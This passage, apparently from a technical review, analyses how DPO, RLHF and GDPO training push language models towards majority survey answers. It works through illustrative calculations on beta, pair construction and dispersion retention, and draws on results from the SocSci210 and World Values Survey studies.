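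Changing the reference instead helps little when beta is low. For the trained model to finish at 60/30/10, the reference must be proportional to p^(1 − 1/beta). With beta at 2, the starting model would have to be at 47/33/19, which is only somewhat flatter than the town's shares. With beta at 0.1, it would have to favour "never" over "every Sunday" by about ten million to one.

Setting beta to 1 also does not protect minority answers if the reference model strongly favours another answer. The model in the early study by Durmus and colleagues gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of American respondents chose it. If the question is simplified to a choice between two answers, training that model on proportional pairs with beta at 1 lowers the probability of "a strong economy" to about 0.95%, because most of the pairs favour the answer that the model already preferred.

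Beta has two meanings that are hard to separate. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) writes it as the strength of the pull towards the reference divided by a scale for how noisy the human judgments are. Under the second meaning, using a low beta means assuming that annotators often err, so that a modest two-to-one split hides a large difference in quality. This makes sense if the annotators are judging which of two summaries is more accurate. But the third of people who prefer B in the A–B pairs about the library aren't making mistakes, and a method that corrects for their answers as noise removes what the survey was meant to measure.

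With an even reference, the formula also describes sampling temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities when it writes. A beta of 0.1 has the same effect as sampling from the town's shares at a temperature of 0.1. In principle, a temperature of 10 would undo the sharpening. That could work for a single answer letter, but in a free-text reply it would also scramble the words. Temperature also cannot fix a model that ranks the answers in the wrong order, as Jo (2026) notes in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*. Jo found that the best single temperature for a small untuned Llama model, tested on questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, reduced the mean Wasserstein distance only from 0.22 to 0.17.

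A larger beta may soften the problem without removing it, but the evidence comes from a quite different task. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) used DPO to train models on the preferences of individual annotators, and the trained models disagreed with each other far too often. Disagreement was 93.9% with beta at 0.1, 79.2% at 0.3 and 72.5% at 0.5. Adding pairs that the whole team shared reduced it to 34.5%, so the composition of the pairs mattered more than beta. The comparison with surveys is loose because the overshoot in that study was in disagreement between models, not in the lead of a modal answer.

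### Comparisons that nobody made

A resident who chose C prefers C to both A and B, so each constructed pair reflects at least one resident's preference. The dataset does not record how residents compare the two answers they did not choose. For example, it does not show whether residents who picked "never" prefer "every Sunday" or "one Sunday a month".

This gap helps match the shares. Suppose the town did vote on every pair of options, that people who chose A or C rank B second, and that people who chose B rank A second. A would beat B by 60 to 40, and both would beat C by 90 to 10. Training with DPO on equal numbers of these three contests, with beta at 1 and an even reference, would produce shares of roughly 55/39/5. Complete and honest comparisons would halve the share of "never", because everyone who dislikes it would vote against it in both of its contests.

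Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that no method can reliably recover first-choice shares from ordinary pairwise comparisons. For example, half the residents of one town might rank three options A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, while half the residents of a second town rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Every pairwise comparison is a tie in both towns, yet A is the first choice of half the residents in the first town and of nobody in the second. Proportional drawing avoids this problem only because whoever builds the pairs already knows the shares and sets the frequencies to match. Comparisons collected from people don't contain that information, so training on them with the same DPO loss could not reliably recover the shares.

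### DPO moved the models away from the shares

On the US data, Yao and colleagues measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between the models' answers and the survey. After supervised fine-tuning, the distance was 0.261 for GPT-2 Large and 0.122 for the larger Pythia-2.8B. After DPO, the distances were 0.385 and 0.352. DPO therefore left both models further from the survey than they had been without preference training, and it nearly tripled the distance for Pythia-2.8B, which had been better calibrated.

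These distances are about as large as opinion collapse would produce. For the library town, a model that always answers A has a distance of 0.49 with base-2 logarithms and 0.40 with natural ones. The match is weak evidence on its own, because the real questions divide differently from the invented one and a model can reach the same distance by favouring the wrong answer. But it is consistent with the direction and rough size that the formula predicts when beta is 0.1. So is the fact that the two models started far apart and ended close together.

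The formula can also guide early stopping. When a model starts from an even reference and is heading toward 99.9% A, it passes near the town's true shares once the gaps between answers reach about a tenth of their final size. A researcher who checked the shares often enough could stop there. When the model starts from a calibrated reference, the first update already moves it away from the shares, so it is better not to train it at all.

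### The cancelling explanation

Yao and colleagues attribute DPO's failure to conflicting preferences, which they say can cancel each other out. Opposing pairs do pull against each other, but they cancel completely only when they are equally common. Otherwise, they balance at the log-odds in the data, which is log 2 for A against B.

Pythia's distance rose from 0.122 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.352 after DPO, so DPO changed the model too much. If this cancelling were the problem, the model would have stayed too close to its reference, and in the extreme case it would have learned nothing from the pairs and stayed at 0.122. Under the modal rule, the pairs never conflict and the loss has no finite stopping point. The minority pairs in proportional data do limit how far the model moves, but with beta at 0.1 the limit takes effect only after A has become a thousand times as likely as B.

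If cancelling is the cause, evenly divided questions should be the worst affected, because their pairs cancel most completely. The overshooting formula predicts only a small effect on them. From an even reference with beta at 0.1, a 51/49 split ends at about 60/40, while a 60/40 split ends at 98/2. Sorting the test questions by the size of the lead would distinguish the two explanations, but an average distance over all questions cannot.

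### Negative margins on minority pairs

The second piece of evidence from Yao and colleagues is the reward margin, u_chosen − u_rejected, the quantity inside the DPO loss. They tracked it during training and found it was negative on pairs where the chosen answer was a minority opinion. On their slides, they take this to show that DPO skews towards majority preferences.

A correctly trained model also has negative margins on some pairs. With an even reference and beta at 1, the trained model matches the town's shares exactly, and its margin is log(0.1/0.6), or −1.79, on the pair "C over A", −1.10 on "C over B" and −0.69 on "B over A". These margins are negative because the town prefers A to B and B to C. For the margins on all pairs to be positive, the model would have to favour A over C and C over A at once.

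Whether a negative margin signals harm depends on the reference and on beta, since the margin measures a change from the reference and says nothing directly about the survey. Take the pair "C over A" again, with beta at 0.1:

- A model that has moved from an even reference to the town's shares has a margin of −0.18.
- A model that started at the shares and stayed there has a margin of zero.
- A model that has reached the minimum of the DPO loss has a margin of −1.79, whatever its reference was.

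The size of the margin can distinguish the first of these models from the third, but its sign alone cannot. Yao and colleagues used a fine-tuned reference model that, at least for Pythia, was already fairly close to the American shares, so a clearly negative margin is reasonable evidence that the model has moved away from minority answers. Their conclusion holds up, but the distances to the survey support it much better than the margins do.

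### GDPO states the belief before the reply

GDPO divides the task in two. The model first predicts a belief, by which Yao and colleagues mean the degree to which a person agrees with a stance, and then writes a reply that fits it. In the library example, the model would produce a token for A, B or C along with a description of the belief, and only then argue for or against Sunday opening. If b is the belief, x the prompt and y the reply, the probability of a reply is

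q(y | x) = Σ_b q(b | x) · q(y | x, b).

The first factor affects how often the model gives each opinion, and the second affects how well it expresses that opinion. The training loss is the sum of the two factors' losses.

The calibration loss compares the predicted beliefs with the group's shares by means of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

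L_cal = Σ_b p(b | x) · log[ p(b | x) / q(b | x) ].

It is zero when the model's beliefs match the shares, and it grows without limit as the model's probability for any answer that people gave approaches zero. For the town, it is 0.20 if the model gives the three beliefs equal probability, 0.35 if it gives them 90%, 9% and 1%, and about 3.0 if it gives them the probabilities that plain DPO with a beta of 0.1 would produce from an equal-probability reference model. Minority answers contribute most of the 3.0. C alone adds 1.6, although only a tenth of the town holds it.

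The second term is the DPO loss with the belief added to the prompt:

L_pref = −log σ( beta · log[q(w | x, b)/ref(w | x, b)] − beta · log[q(l | x, b)/ref(l | x, b)] ).

Here b is the belief that the chosen reply w expresses, and l is a reply that expresses a different belief. This loss no longer reflects the town's disagreement, because the reply in favour of "never" always wins when b is "never" and always loses when b is "every Sunday".

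These pairs are one-sided, like those of the modal rule, so the second loss has no finite minimum either. Collapse is useful here because a model that has stated the belief "never" should argue for it every time, and the calibration loss already determines how often the model states that belief. The belief appears in L_pref only as a condition, so beta no longer acts as an exponent on the shares. The two losses can still interfere with each other through the network's shared weights. An update that improves replies may also shift the predicted beliefs, but the calibration loss then pushes them back.

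The preference loss can still move probability to text outside the pairs, as plain DPO does. *Rethinking DPO* shows this in a toy experiment with four prompts, four possible responses to each, and one training pair per prompt. On some prompts, DPO mainly lowered the probability of the rejected response, and that probability went to responses outside the pair. Adding a term that directly rewards the chosen response prevented this, but GDPO has no such term for the reply.

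### How much of the gain comes from calibration

On the same US data, GDPO reached a Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.188 with GPT-2 Large, half of DPO's distance, and 0.068 with Pythia-2.8B, a fifth of DPO's. Yao and colleagues also tested GDPO on Amazon movie reviews written by people. They report that it steadily narrowed the gap to the target distribution during training, while DPO failed to match that distribution.

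However, DPO at beta 0.1 is a weak baseline. Supervised fine-tuning had already reached 0.261 with GPT-2 Large and 0.122 with Pythia, so leaving out the DPO stage recovers 63% and 81% of GDPO's advantage over DPO. Supervised fine-tuning is the more informative comparison, and GDPO improves on it by 0.073 and 0.054.

Both methods' losses are lowest when the model's probabilities match the shares, so this smaller gain needs another explanation. One possible explanation is that supervised fine-tuning uses only sampled answers, while the calibration loss uses the share itself. With 30 examples of a question, the observed frequency of a 10% answer has a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points. Supervised fine-tuning also spreads its loss over every word of a reply, so the few words that determine which opinion it expresses have little weight, while GDPO's first term compares only beliefs.

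If that is right, the calibration loss should work without any preference pairs. Jo came close to testing this by training Llama-3.2 1B on survey shares alone, with a cross-entropy loss on the answer letter that differs from the Kullback–Leibler divergence only by a constant. The mean Wasserstein distance fell from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions that the model had not seen in training. Yao and colleagues used a different model, dataset and distance measure, so the two sets of figures can't be compared directly. But Jo's result suggests that the calibration term can bring a model closer to a population without DPO. The preference term contributes the ability to argue for an opinion in conversation once the model has picked it.

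That second ability matters for minority opinions too, because Yao and colleagues compute the distance from the predicted beliefs and check separately whether the replies are consistent with them. Suppose the town's model predicts beliefs at exactly 60/30/10 but expresses the stated belief only 90% of the time. If the errors divide equally between the other two opinions, the shares in the replies are 56% for A, 30.5% for B and 13.5% for C. If the errors all go to the most popular opinion, the shares are 64/27/9. The distance on beliefs is zero in both cases. A study that uses the replies, for example by having simulated residents debate the library's hours, should measure the shares again in the text.

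### An answer that 8% gave

Yao and colleagues illustrate the difference with a test question where one answer had a share of 8%. The model trained with GDPO expressed this minority opinion, while the one trained with DPO answered "About right", which was not an option for that question. Other survey questions often offer this phrase, so the model may have carried it over from one of them. DPO also tends to move probability to responses outside the pairs, which could also explain the answer, but a single output can't show which was the cause.

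The example is weak evidence of calibration. A calibrated model gives an 8% answer about once in twelve replies, but a model that overcorrected and gave it half of the time would be more likely to produce the example. The average distances are better evidence, but they can hide the loss of a minority opinion. If a model shifted the whole 8% to the most common answer and matched the survey on the others, the distance for that question would be only about 0.2. Drawing a hundred or more replies to each question and counting the answers would show whether the model gives minority answers at the right rate.

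### Small models and labelled beliefs

GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B are unlike the instruction-tuned models that people now use to simulate respondents. Earlier training has already skewed a newer model strongly toward certain answers, so the reference model may start further from the survey shares, and the predicted beliefs may be harder to shift. No one seems to have published a replication of GDPO on larger models.

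The later comparison by Wang and colleagues used the same two models. On their REAL-PREF dataset, whose prompts contain clues to the user's background, GDPO had a higher win rate than DPO with both GPT2-Large (61.8 against 58.6) and Pythia (38.9 against 31.9), but its accuracy on the inferred intention was slightly lower with both. Neither score measures distance to survey shares. The two methods nearly tied on GlobalOpinionQA-Ext, which is less surprising given their loss functions. That dataset marks the same answer as chosen in every pair for a question, so a calibration target estimated from its pairs would be 100% for the modal answer, and GDPO would train the model towards the collapse it was designed to prevent.

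Wang and colleagues object that GDPO depends heavily on an accurate division into beliefs. Kim and colleagues likewise criticize belief-conditioned methods for assuming that the groups behind the preferences are known, which they often are not. This is a serious problem for ordinary preference data, where an annotator prefers one reply to another and gives no reason. It is less serious for surveys, which come with a fixed list of answers and the share of respondents who chose each. The problem also arises when a belief has to be inferred from free text, as with the "somewhat bad" reply that begins with pros and cons, or when a question is new and nobody has written its options.

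Each model also represents a single country. The American model learns one set of shares per question, so it can reproduce the national share of people holding a minority opinion without learning who they are. In the library town, "never" is far more common among residents under 35 than among older residents. A GDPO model trained on the town's overall shares would give "never" at the same rate whether the prompt described a student or a pensioner, unless it had learned the difference in earlier training. Separate calibration targets for each age group would fix this in principle, but they require individual survey records, and each target would be based on fewer respondents.

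## Setting one respondent's answer against another's

With individual survey records, a pair can also come from two people. The chosen answer is one respondent's, the rejected answer is a different one that another respondent gave to the same question, and the prompt describes the first respondent. For example, a 29-year-old in the library town who answered "never" (C) could be matched with a neighbour who answered A, giving the pair "C over A" with the 29-year-old's age in the prompt. This method doesn't require computing the shares first, because common answers appear as the chosen answer more often than rare ones.

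### Pairs from 210 experiments

Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) built such pairs in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*. They used SocSci210, a dataset they assembled from a US programme that runs survey experiments on nationally representative samples. The dataset contains 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. Participants read one or more versions of a text, called conditions, and answered questions on an ordered scale or with yes or no. The prompt lists a participant's demographic details, such as age, education and ideology, followed by the text and the question.

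For each pair, Kolluri and colleagues used one participant's answer as the chosen response. For the rejected response, they used the answer of a randomly selected participant who had seen the same condition and question but answered differently. The pair does not include the second participant's demographic details.

They trained instruction-tuned versions of Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on 170 of the experiments and tested them on the other 40. Their accuracy score, which gives partial credit, is 100 minus the average gap between the predicted and actual answers as a percentage of the scale's length. To compare distributions, they rescaled every question to run from 0 to 1 and computed the Wasserstein-1 distance for each combination of condition and question. Uniform guessing gives a distance of 0.203. Resampling the human answers gives 0.125, roughly the best a model could be expected to do.

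| Model | Accuracy | Wasserstein-1 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B before fine-tuning | 70.3 | 0.219 |
| Llama3-8B after SFT | 69.1 | 0.153 |
| Llama3-8B after DPO | 72.6 | 0.185 |
| Qwen2.5-14B before fine-tuning | 72.9 | 0.205 |
| Qwen2.5-14B after SFT | 69.5 | 0.151 |
| Qwen2.5-14B after DPO | 74.0 | 0.181 |

SFT matched the human distributions better, and DPO predicted individuals better. On distributions, DPO achieved about half of SFT's improvement.

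The gap between the methods was wider on new conditions from experiments that were partly in the training data. There, SFT cut Llama's distance from 0.219 to 0.077, while DPO only reached 0.208, worse than the 0.180 from uniform guessing. SFT was also more accurate, at 74.2 against 71.2. On new questions from familiar experiments, DPO left the distance unchanged at 0.225, while SFT reduced it to 0.125. DPO is therefore more accurate only on some tests, and it matched the distributions less closely than SFT in all of these comparisons.

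A good guess about one person's answer often misrepresents the spread of answers in a group, so a model can score well on accuracy without matching the distribution. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of ten 42-year-old men, of whom five answer 0, two answer 1 and three answer 2. Under their scoring, a model that always predicts 1, the least common answer, gets 60, while one that draws answers from the true shares averages 54. In the real data, always predicting the middle of the scale scored higher than sampling from the true distribution in 30% of the test experiments.

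They also compared the spread of the answers. On the rescaled questions, the standard deviation was 0.192 for human answers, 0.195 for Llama after SFT (a dispersion retention of 1.02), and 0.154 for GPT-4o without fine-tuning (0.80). They don't report the spread for the DPO models, so those models' larger distances could come from reduced spread, from answers in the wrong part of the scale, or from both.

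The settings for generating answers also made rare opinions less likely to appear. The fine-tuned models used a temperature of 0.6 and sampled only from the most likely answers that together reached 90% of the probability. With these settings, a model that had learned the library town's shares exactly would produce a 76/24/0 split, with no "never" answers. The same settings applied to SFT and DPO, so the comparison between them is still fair, but the scores may understate how much minority opinion either model had learned.

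### What the pairs teach

The end point of training follows from a short calculation, under the same assumptions as before. Let p_i be the share of answer i among people who match the description in the prompt, and g_i its share in the whole pool of respondents. Suppose that each respondent supplies one pair, and that whoever builds the pairs keeps redrawing the other respondent until the two answers differ. The pair "i over j" then has probability p_i · g_j / (1 − g_i), because the redrawing rules out i. The reverse pair has probability p_j · g_i / (1 − g_j). Dividing one by the other gives odds of exactly the Bradley–Terry form, with the score

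r_i = log p_i − log[g_i(1 − g_i)].

The first term is the same as under proportional drawing. The second depends on how popular the answer is in the pool. When there are many options and each has a small share, g_i(1 − g_i) is close to g_i, so the score is roughly log(p_i/g_i), which measures how much more common an answer is among people like this respondent than among everyone. With only two options, g_i(1 − g_i) is the same for both and cancels out, so yes-or-no questions give the same result as proportional drawing.

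If the description carries no information about the answer, p_i equals g_i and the score reduces to −log(1 − g_i). For the library question, with beta at 1 and an even reference model, training ends at about 50/28/22, which is flatter than the town's 60/30/10 because popular answers are now both chosen and rejected more often. A still has the highest score, though, and a low beta magnifies its lead. At 0.05, the value in Ziaei's study, A becomes about 73,000 times as likely as B and 11 million times as likely as C.

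An informative description produces a different error. In the library town, 26% of residents under 35 answered "never" (C), compared with 6% of older residents. Suppose the younger group divides 44/30/26 overall, so that the older group must divide 64/30/6. A model trained on pairs drawn from the whole town learns that a young resident answers 30/23/47 when beta is 1, and "never" 99.99% of the time when beta is 0.05. Yet more young residents wanted the library open every Sunday (44%) than said "never" (26%). The model has in effect learned a stereotype, because it favors the group's most distinctive answer over its most common one.

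With beta at 0.05, the same model gives "every Sunday" as the answer for nearly every older resident. Across the town, its answers come to 80/0/20. "One Sunday a month" disappears, although 30% of each age group chose it, because it doesn't distinguish the groups. Nearly everyone in each age group now gets the same answer, yet dispersion retention is 1.19, which suggests slightly too much variety.

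### Where the rejected answer comes from

In the next table, the chosen answers always follow the 44/30/26 split of residents under 35, and only the source of the rejected answers changes. The table shows this group's end points, starting from an even reference model, as rounded percentages for A, B and C.

| Source of the rejected answer | Beta 1 | Beta 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among the other options | 44/30/26 | 99.95/0.05/0.003 |
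| Another resident under 35, redrawn until the answers differ | 39/31/30 | 98.5/1.1/0.4 |
| Any resident, redrawn until the answers differ | 30/23/47 | 0.01/under 0.001/99.99 |
| Any resident, dropping pairs that agree | 17/23/60 | under 0.001/under 0.001/over 99.999 |

At a low beta, opinion collapses when the model answers as young residents. Nearly all its answers favor either opening the library every Sunday or keeping it closed, depending on the source of the rejected answers.

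The last two rows differ only in whether a program looks for another partner or discards the pair when two respondents agree. Kolluri and colleagues write that they ensured the responses differed, which fits either version. Discarding removes more of the respondents who gave popular answers, since they agree with their partners more often. The score then becomes exactly log(p_i/g_i). If the description carries no information, every comparison is evenly split and training leaves the reference model unchanged. This would protect a calibrated reference model, but the same rule exaggerates group differences the most when the description is informative.

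In ordinary preference data, people compare two given responses, and sampling determines which pairs they compare. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves that the end point of DPO is independent of this sampling only if people's preferences have exactly the Bradley–Terry form. Otherwise, the end point depends on the sampling even with infinite data. Survey pairs are even more sensitive, because the source of the rejected answers determines the odds themselves. The rows of the table therefore have different end points, even though the odds in every row have exactly the Bradley–Terry form.

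For the same reason, not every result about sampling carries over. The paper finds that sampling closer to uniform makes a DPO-trained model less concentrated, but the reverse happens in the library example with an uninformative description and beta at 1. Drawing the rejected answers uniformly gives 60/30/10, while drawing them from the town gives the flatter 50/28/22.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, estimated how often the way alternatives are sampled would affect rankings of real opinions. They show that, relative to its reference model, DPO ranks responses by their Borda count, meaning how often people prefer a response to a randomly drawn alternative. An option's rank therefore depends on which alternatives it is compared with. From 1,519 questions in 19 Pew surveys, they inferred how strongly different groups favoured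 each option and calculated the rankings under different sampling distributions. A change in sampling could alter the ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136. In half of the cases, shifting less than 23% of the draws was enough.

One of the questions asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric car for their next purchase, with four options from "very likely" to "not at all likely". With uniform sampling, the third option ranked first, although it ranked only second or third among Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned to neither party. These rankings come from a choice model fitted to the survey shares, and nobody trained a language model on them. They do suggest that sensitivity to sampling can occur with real survey data as well as in contrived examples.

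The theory also supports drawing the rejected answers from the reference model itself. Pan and colleagues point out that DPO then ends at the distribution of the chosen answers if beta is 1. The trained model's shares for residents under 35 would be 44/30/26, whatever the reference model's own shares were. The draws must be independent, so the builder must allow pairs in which the reference model's answer matches the respondent's. At lower values of beta, training would overcorrect a slightly miscalibrated reference model. With beta at 0.05, the trained model misses the shares in the opposite direction, by 19 times the original error on a logarithmic scale.

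*Differential Information* (Won, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a disagreement about whether rejected responses should be much worse than chosen ones or only slightly different. On an ordered survey scale, the answer that contrasts most with a respondent's own is always at one end, so a rule that always rejected the most contrasting answer would never reject a middle one. A middle answer such as "One Sunday a month" would win every comparison it appeared in, and the loss would have no finite minimum as the model moved towards that answer.

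### The same rule on the World Values Survey

Ziaei applied Kolluri and colleagues' rule to World Values Survey records from twelve countries, using 15 questions for training and six others for testing. Each prompt described a respondent in about 60 words, covering age, gender, country, religion, trust in other people, civic involvement and position on two scales of cultural values. Ziaei trained the model with DPO on 100,000 pairs, with beta set to 0.05 and the starting model as the reference.

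Ziaei tested two models, Qwen 3.5 9B and Tulu 3 70B. Tulu 3 is a public series of models built from Llama 3.1, with a copy saved after each stage of general post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. The table shows results on 10,000 test answers. Accuracy is the percentage of exact matches. The other two measures are averaged across combinations of country and question and use the questions' original four- or ten-point scales.

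| Model | Accuracy | Wasserstein-1 distance | Dispersion retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, before post-training | 50.3 | 0.52 | 1.22 |
| Tulu 3 70B, after general SFT | 51.2 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Tulu 3 70B, after general DPO | 49.7 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| The same model after DPO on survey pairs | 57.9 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, before survey training | 38.4 | 1.01 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B after SFT on survey answers | 52.9 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
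| Qwen 3.5 9B after DPO on survey pairs | 53.0 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

DPO on survey pairs made both models more accurate and reduced their spread. As baselines, always giving each question's most common answer scores 52.6%, and always giving each country's most common answer scores 63.2%, with no spread. The fine-tuned Qwen models predict individuals' answers no better than the first baseline. Tulu does better than the first but worse than the second, which has the advantage of being made from the test data.

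The Wasserstein-1 distance fell even though the answers became less spread out, because the distance also depends on where the answers lie on the scale. Suppose a model answers the library question 20/60/20 before training and 80/20/0 after. Its distance to the town's 60/30/10 falls from 0.5 to 0.3, and its dispersion retention falls from 0.94 to 0.60. The model's average answer is now closer to the town's, but the model no longer ever answers that the library should close, as 10% of the town does.

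On Qwen, DPO came closer to the human distributions than SFT did, whereas on SocSci210 SFT came closer. The two results come from different models and questions, and Ziaei always took the most likely answer instead of sampling, which may hide some of the variety that SFT preserved.

### Spread lost before the survey training

Most of Tulu's loss of spread occurred before it was trained on any survey pairs. Llama 3.1 started with a spread of 1.22, compared with 1 for people's answers. The first stage of general post-training cut this to 0.59, general DPO raised it slightly to 0.64, and training on survey pairs then reduced it to 0.50. General post-training accounts for 0.36 of the final shortfall from the human level, and the survey pairs for 0.14.

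The second figure may be too high. Two of the six test questions also count toward the value scales in the respondents' descriptions, so the prompt contains part of the answer. On the other four, survey pairs lowered Tulu's retention only from 0.50 to 0.43, while accuracy rose from 58.7% to 64.2%. Qwen's retention fell from 0.73 to 0.64 on the same four questions, about as much as on all six.

Not all of the spread that Llama lost was worth keeping, because the value of 1.22 includes noise. But before post-training, Llama's distance to the human distributions was 0.52, the lowest of any model in the study. General post-training raised it to 0.69. Training on 100,000 survey pairs then reversed most of that increase, lowering the distance to 0.55.

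Newer models without survey training also give too little variety. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), two people of the same sex, age group, education and region chose an identical pair of options 3.7% to 7.6% of the time. Two personas played by GPT-6-sol, a recent OpenAI model, did so 46% to 47% of the time. The personas' regions were slightly broader than the survey's, which should, if anything, have made them agree less.

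Such a model's answers show little disagreement to begin with, so comparing the model only before and after survey training can make the survey pairs look almost harmless.

### Nigeria and the other low-retention countries

For some countries, the loss of spread is much larger than the average across countries. After DPO on survey pairs, Tulu retained 87% of the human spread for Great Britain but 16% for Ethiopia and 11% for Nigeria. Its accuracy was higher for Nigeria (60.9%) than for Great Britain (53.5%), so a researcher who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the model simulates Nigerians better than Britons.

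This gap also began in general post-training. Before post-training, Llama 3.1 had almost the same retention for the five Western countries in the study (1.21) as for the other seven (1.22). After general SFT, the figures were 0.81 and 0.43. Training on survey pairs later lowered them from 0.86 and 0.49 to 0.76 and 0.33. Ziaei suggests that the non-Western countries may be less well represented in the pre-training data, though the study does not measure this. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the gap in spread appeared only after post-training began. Qwen hardly shows a gap at any stage, so the pair rule alone does not produce one.

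Ziaei also considers whether the descriptions contain too little information. A predictor that gave the average answer for each description would retain about 0.31 of the human spread. The model's answers for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya all retain less than the same benchmark calculated for each country. Ziaei concludes that the model discards variation that the descriptions support.

The conclusion may be right, but the benchmark applies only to a model that predicts averages. A model that names the most common answer for each description can retain none of the spread, even when it reads the description perfectly. In the library town, both age groups most often say "every Sunday", so this model would give everyone that answer. A predictor of averages would retain 0.24 there, because the two groups have different means. A model that sampled from each group's shares would retain all of the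 spread, however little the description contained, although a short description would still limit how well it could guess individual answers.

### A question about wife-beating

The most extreme case is a question about whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, on a scale from 1 ("never") to 10 ("always"). After training on survey pairs, Tulu predicted 1 for all 1,544 respondents in the eleven countries where it was asked, which was correct for 79% of them. In Kenya, respondents' average answer was 3.44, with a standard deviation of 2.95.

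Ziaei describes 1 as the socially desirable answer, which DPO reinforces. Two other results in the study make it doubtful that the survey pairs were responsible. GPT-4o also answered 1 every time without any survey training, and Qwen, trained on the same kind of pairs, had a dispersion retention of 1.02 on this question. The more likely cause is Tulu's earlier training as an assistant, since developers have good reason to train an assistant to condemn domestic violence.

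The question was also not among the 15 used for training, so the model saw no pairs reflecting how Kenyans divide on it. According to the calculation for this pair rule, training should exaggerate what is distinctive about each country, at least if the rejected answers come from all twelve countries together. For Kenya, that would have meant more answers above 1. Whatever the model learned from the pairs about national differences did not carry over to this question.

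For someone who wants an assistant, answer 1 is right. For someone who studies attitudes to domestic violence, the lost answers are the subject of the research, and a simulated survey would make it look as if the problem did not exist. Ziaei calls this kind of collapse harmless on near-unanimous questions such as the importance of family, where models match about 88% to 90% of respondents and keep less than a quarter of the spread. That is reasonable when the aim is to guess individuals' answers, but a tenth of the respondents, the same share as want the library closed on Sundays, are still left out.

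### Raising the temperature

If the minority answers were still the model's second or third choices, sampling would bring some of them back. Ziaei tested this by raising the temperature of both DPO-trained models from 0, which always selects the most likely answer, to 1, which samples from the model's own probabilities. This changed only 3.7% of Tulu's answers and 7.1% of Qwen's. Dispersion retention rose from 0.50 to 0.51 for Tulu and from 0.62 to 0.65 for Qwen, while the Wasserstein-1 distances changed by at most 0.01.

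A calibrated model would depart from its top answer far more often, in about a third of cases, because even the most common answer in each country fits only 63.2% of respondents. Tulu's probabilities are therefore much too concentrated, as the formula predicts for a beta of 0.05.

Ziaei did not repeat the sweep on the models as they were before survey training, so it cannot show whether the survey pairs caused the concentration. Tulu may already have put nearly all of its probability on one answer. Temperatures above 1 are also untested.

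### Mixing in a second model

Ziaei also tried a fix that needs no further training. It sends a random 5% of the prompts to Qwen without survey training and the other 95% to the survey-trained Tulu. On 8,005 test answers, this raised dispersion retention from 0.51 to 0.62 overall and from 0.13 to 0.36 for Nigeria. It also lowered the Wasserstein-1 distance from 0.54 to 0.51, but accuracy fell from 58.3% to 57.0%.

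A 5% mixture could hardly have closed the remaining gap, which Ziaei takes as evidence of a deeper fault that mixing outputs cannot fix. Larger mixtures did restore more spread. On a separate development set of 1,995 answers, sending 20% of the prompts to Qwen gave a retention of 0.82, and sending half gave a nearly perfect 0.98. The 20% mixture also matched the human answers better than Tulu alone, with a distance of 0.55 compared with 0.60, but the even mixture matched them worse, with a distance of 0.70.

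The reason is that mixing in Qwen adds answers that differ from Tulu's, but many of them also differ from the respondents'. Before survey training, Qwen matched only 18.5% of respondents on the question about wife-beating and 9.9% on whether homosexuality is justifiable. Ziaei calls Qwen an unaligned model, although it is an instruction-tuned chat model. Llama 3.1 before post-training had the lowest distance in the study and might have been a better source of variety, but Ziaei did not test it in the mixture.

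Prompting is another partial fix, which Ziaei tested on GPT-4o with 2,130 of the test answers. The prompt asked for a probability for each option instead of a single answer, and a program sampled from those probabilities. On the wife-beating question, dispersion retention rose from 0 to 1.02. On the importance of family it reached 2.02, so the sampled answers showed far more disagreement than there is among people, who nearly all agree on that question. Over all six questions, the Wasserstein-1 distance fell from 0.63 to 0.57 and accuracy fell from 51.2% to 39.5%. Part of the drop in accuracy is expected when answers are sampled instead of always being the modal answer.

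## Rewards and penalties that keep or lose the shares

The training objective can also determine whether a model keeps minority answers, even when the survey data is unchanged. This is clearest in reinforcement learning, where the model samples its own answers and training raises the probability of those that score well. Some scoring rules favour a model that reproduces the group's shares, while others favour one that always gives the most common answer.

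### An exact reward can still lose the minority

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method that DPO simplifies, a reward model first learns from comparisons to score responses. Training then maximizes

Σ_i q_i · r_i − beta · Σ_i q_i · log(q_i/ref_i).

The first sum is the expected reward. The second is a penalty for diverging from the reference model, weighted by beta. The expression is highest when q_i is proportional to ref_i · exp(r_i/beta), and DPO also converges to this distribution.

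Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that this objective can misrepresent people's preferences even if the reward model is perfect. For the library question, a perfect reward is r_i = log p_i, because the difference between two rewards is then the log-odds between the two answers. With this reward, the trained model's probabilities are proportional to ref_i · p_i^(1/beta), the same result as DPO on pairs drawn in proportion to the shares. Reproducing the shares therefore again requires a beta of 1 and a reference model that gives each answer equal probability.

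Neither condition is usual. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) puts typical values of beta between 0.01 and 0.1 and concludes that both RLHF and DPO vastly overrepresent majority preferences. With beta at 0.01 and a reference model that gives both answers equal probability, a 51/49 split becomes 98/2. Even with beta at 1, the exact reward moves a model that starts at 90/9/1 to 95/5/0.2, which is further from the town's 60/30/10.

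If the reference model gives an answer zero probability, the answer stays at zero after training, however many people hold it. Xiao and colleagues call this extreme case preference collapse. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical overview, uses the same term for training without any penalty, where the model always gives the highest-scoring response. A stronger penalty would fix that problem, whereas the collapse Xiao and colleagues describe comes from the penalty itself.

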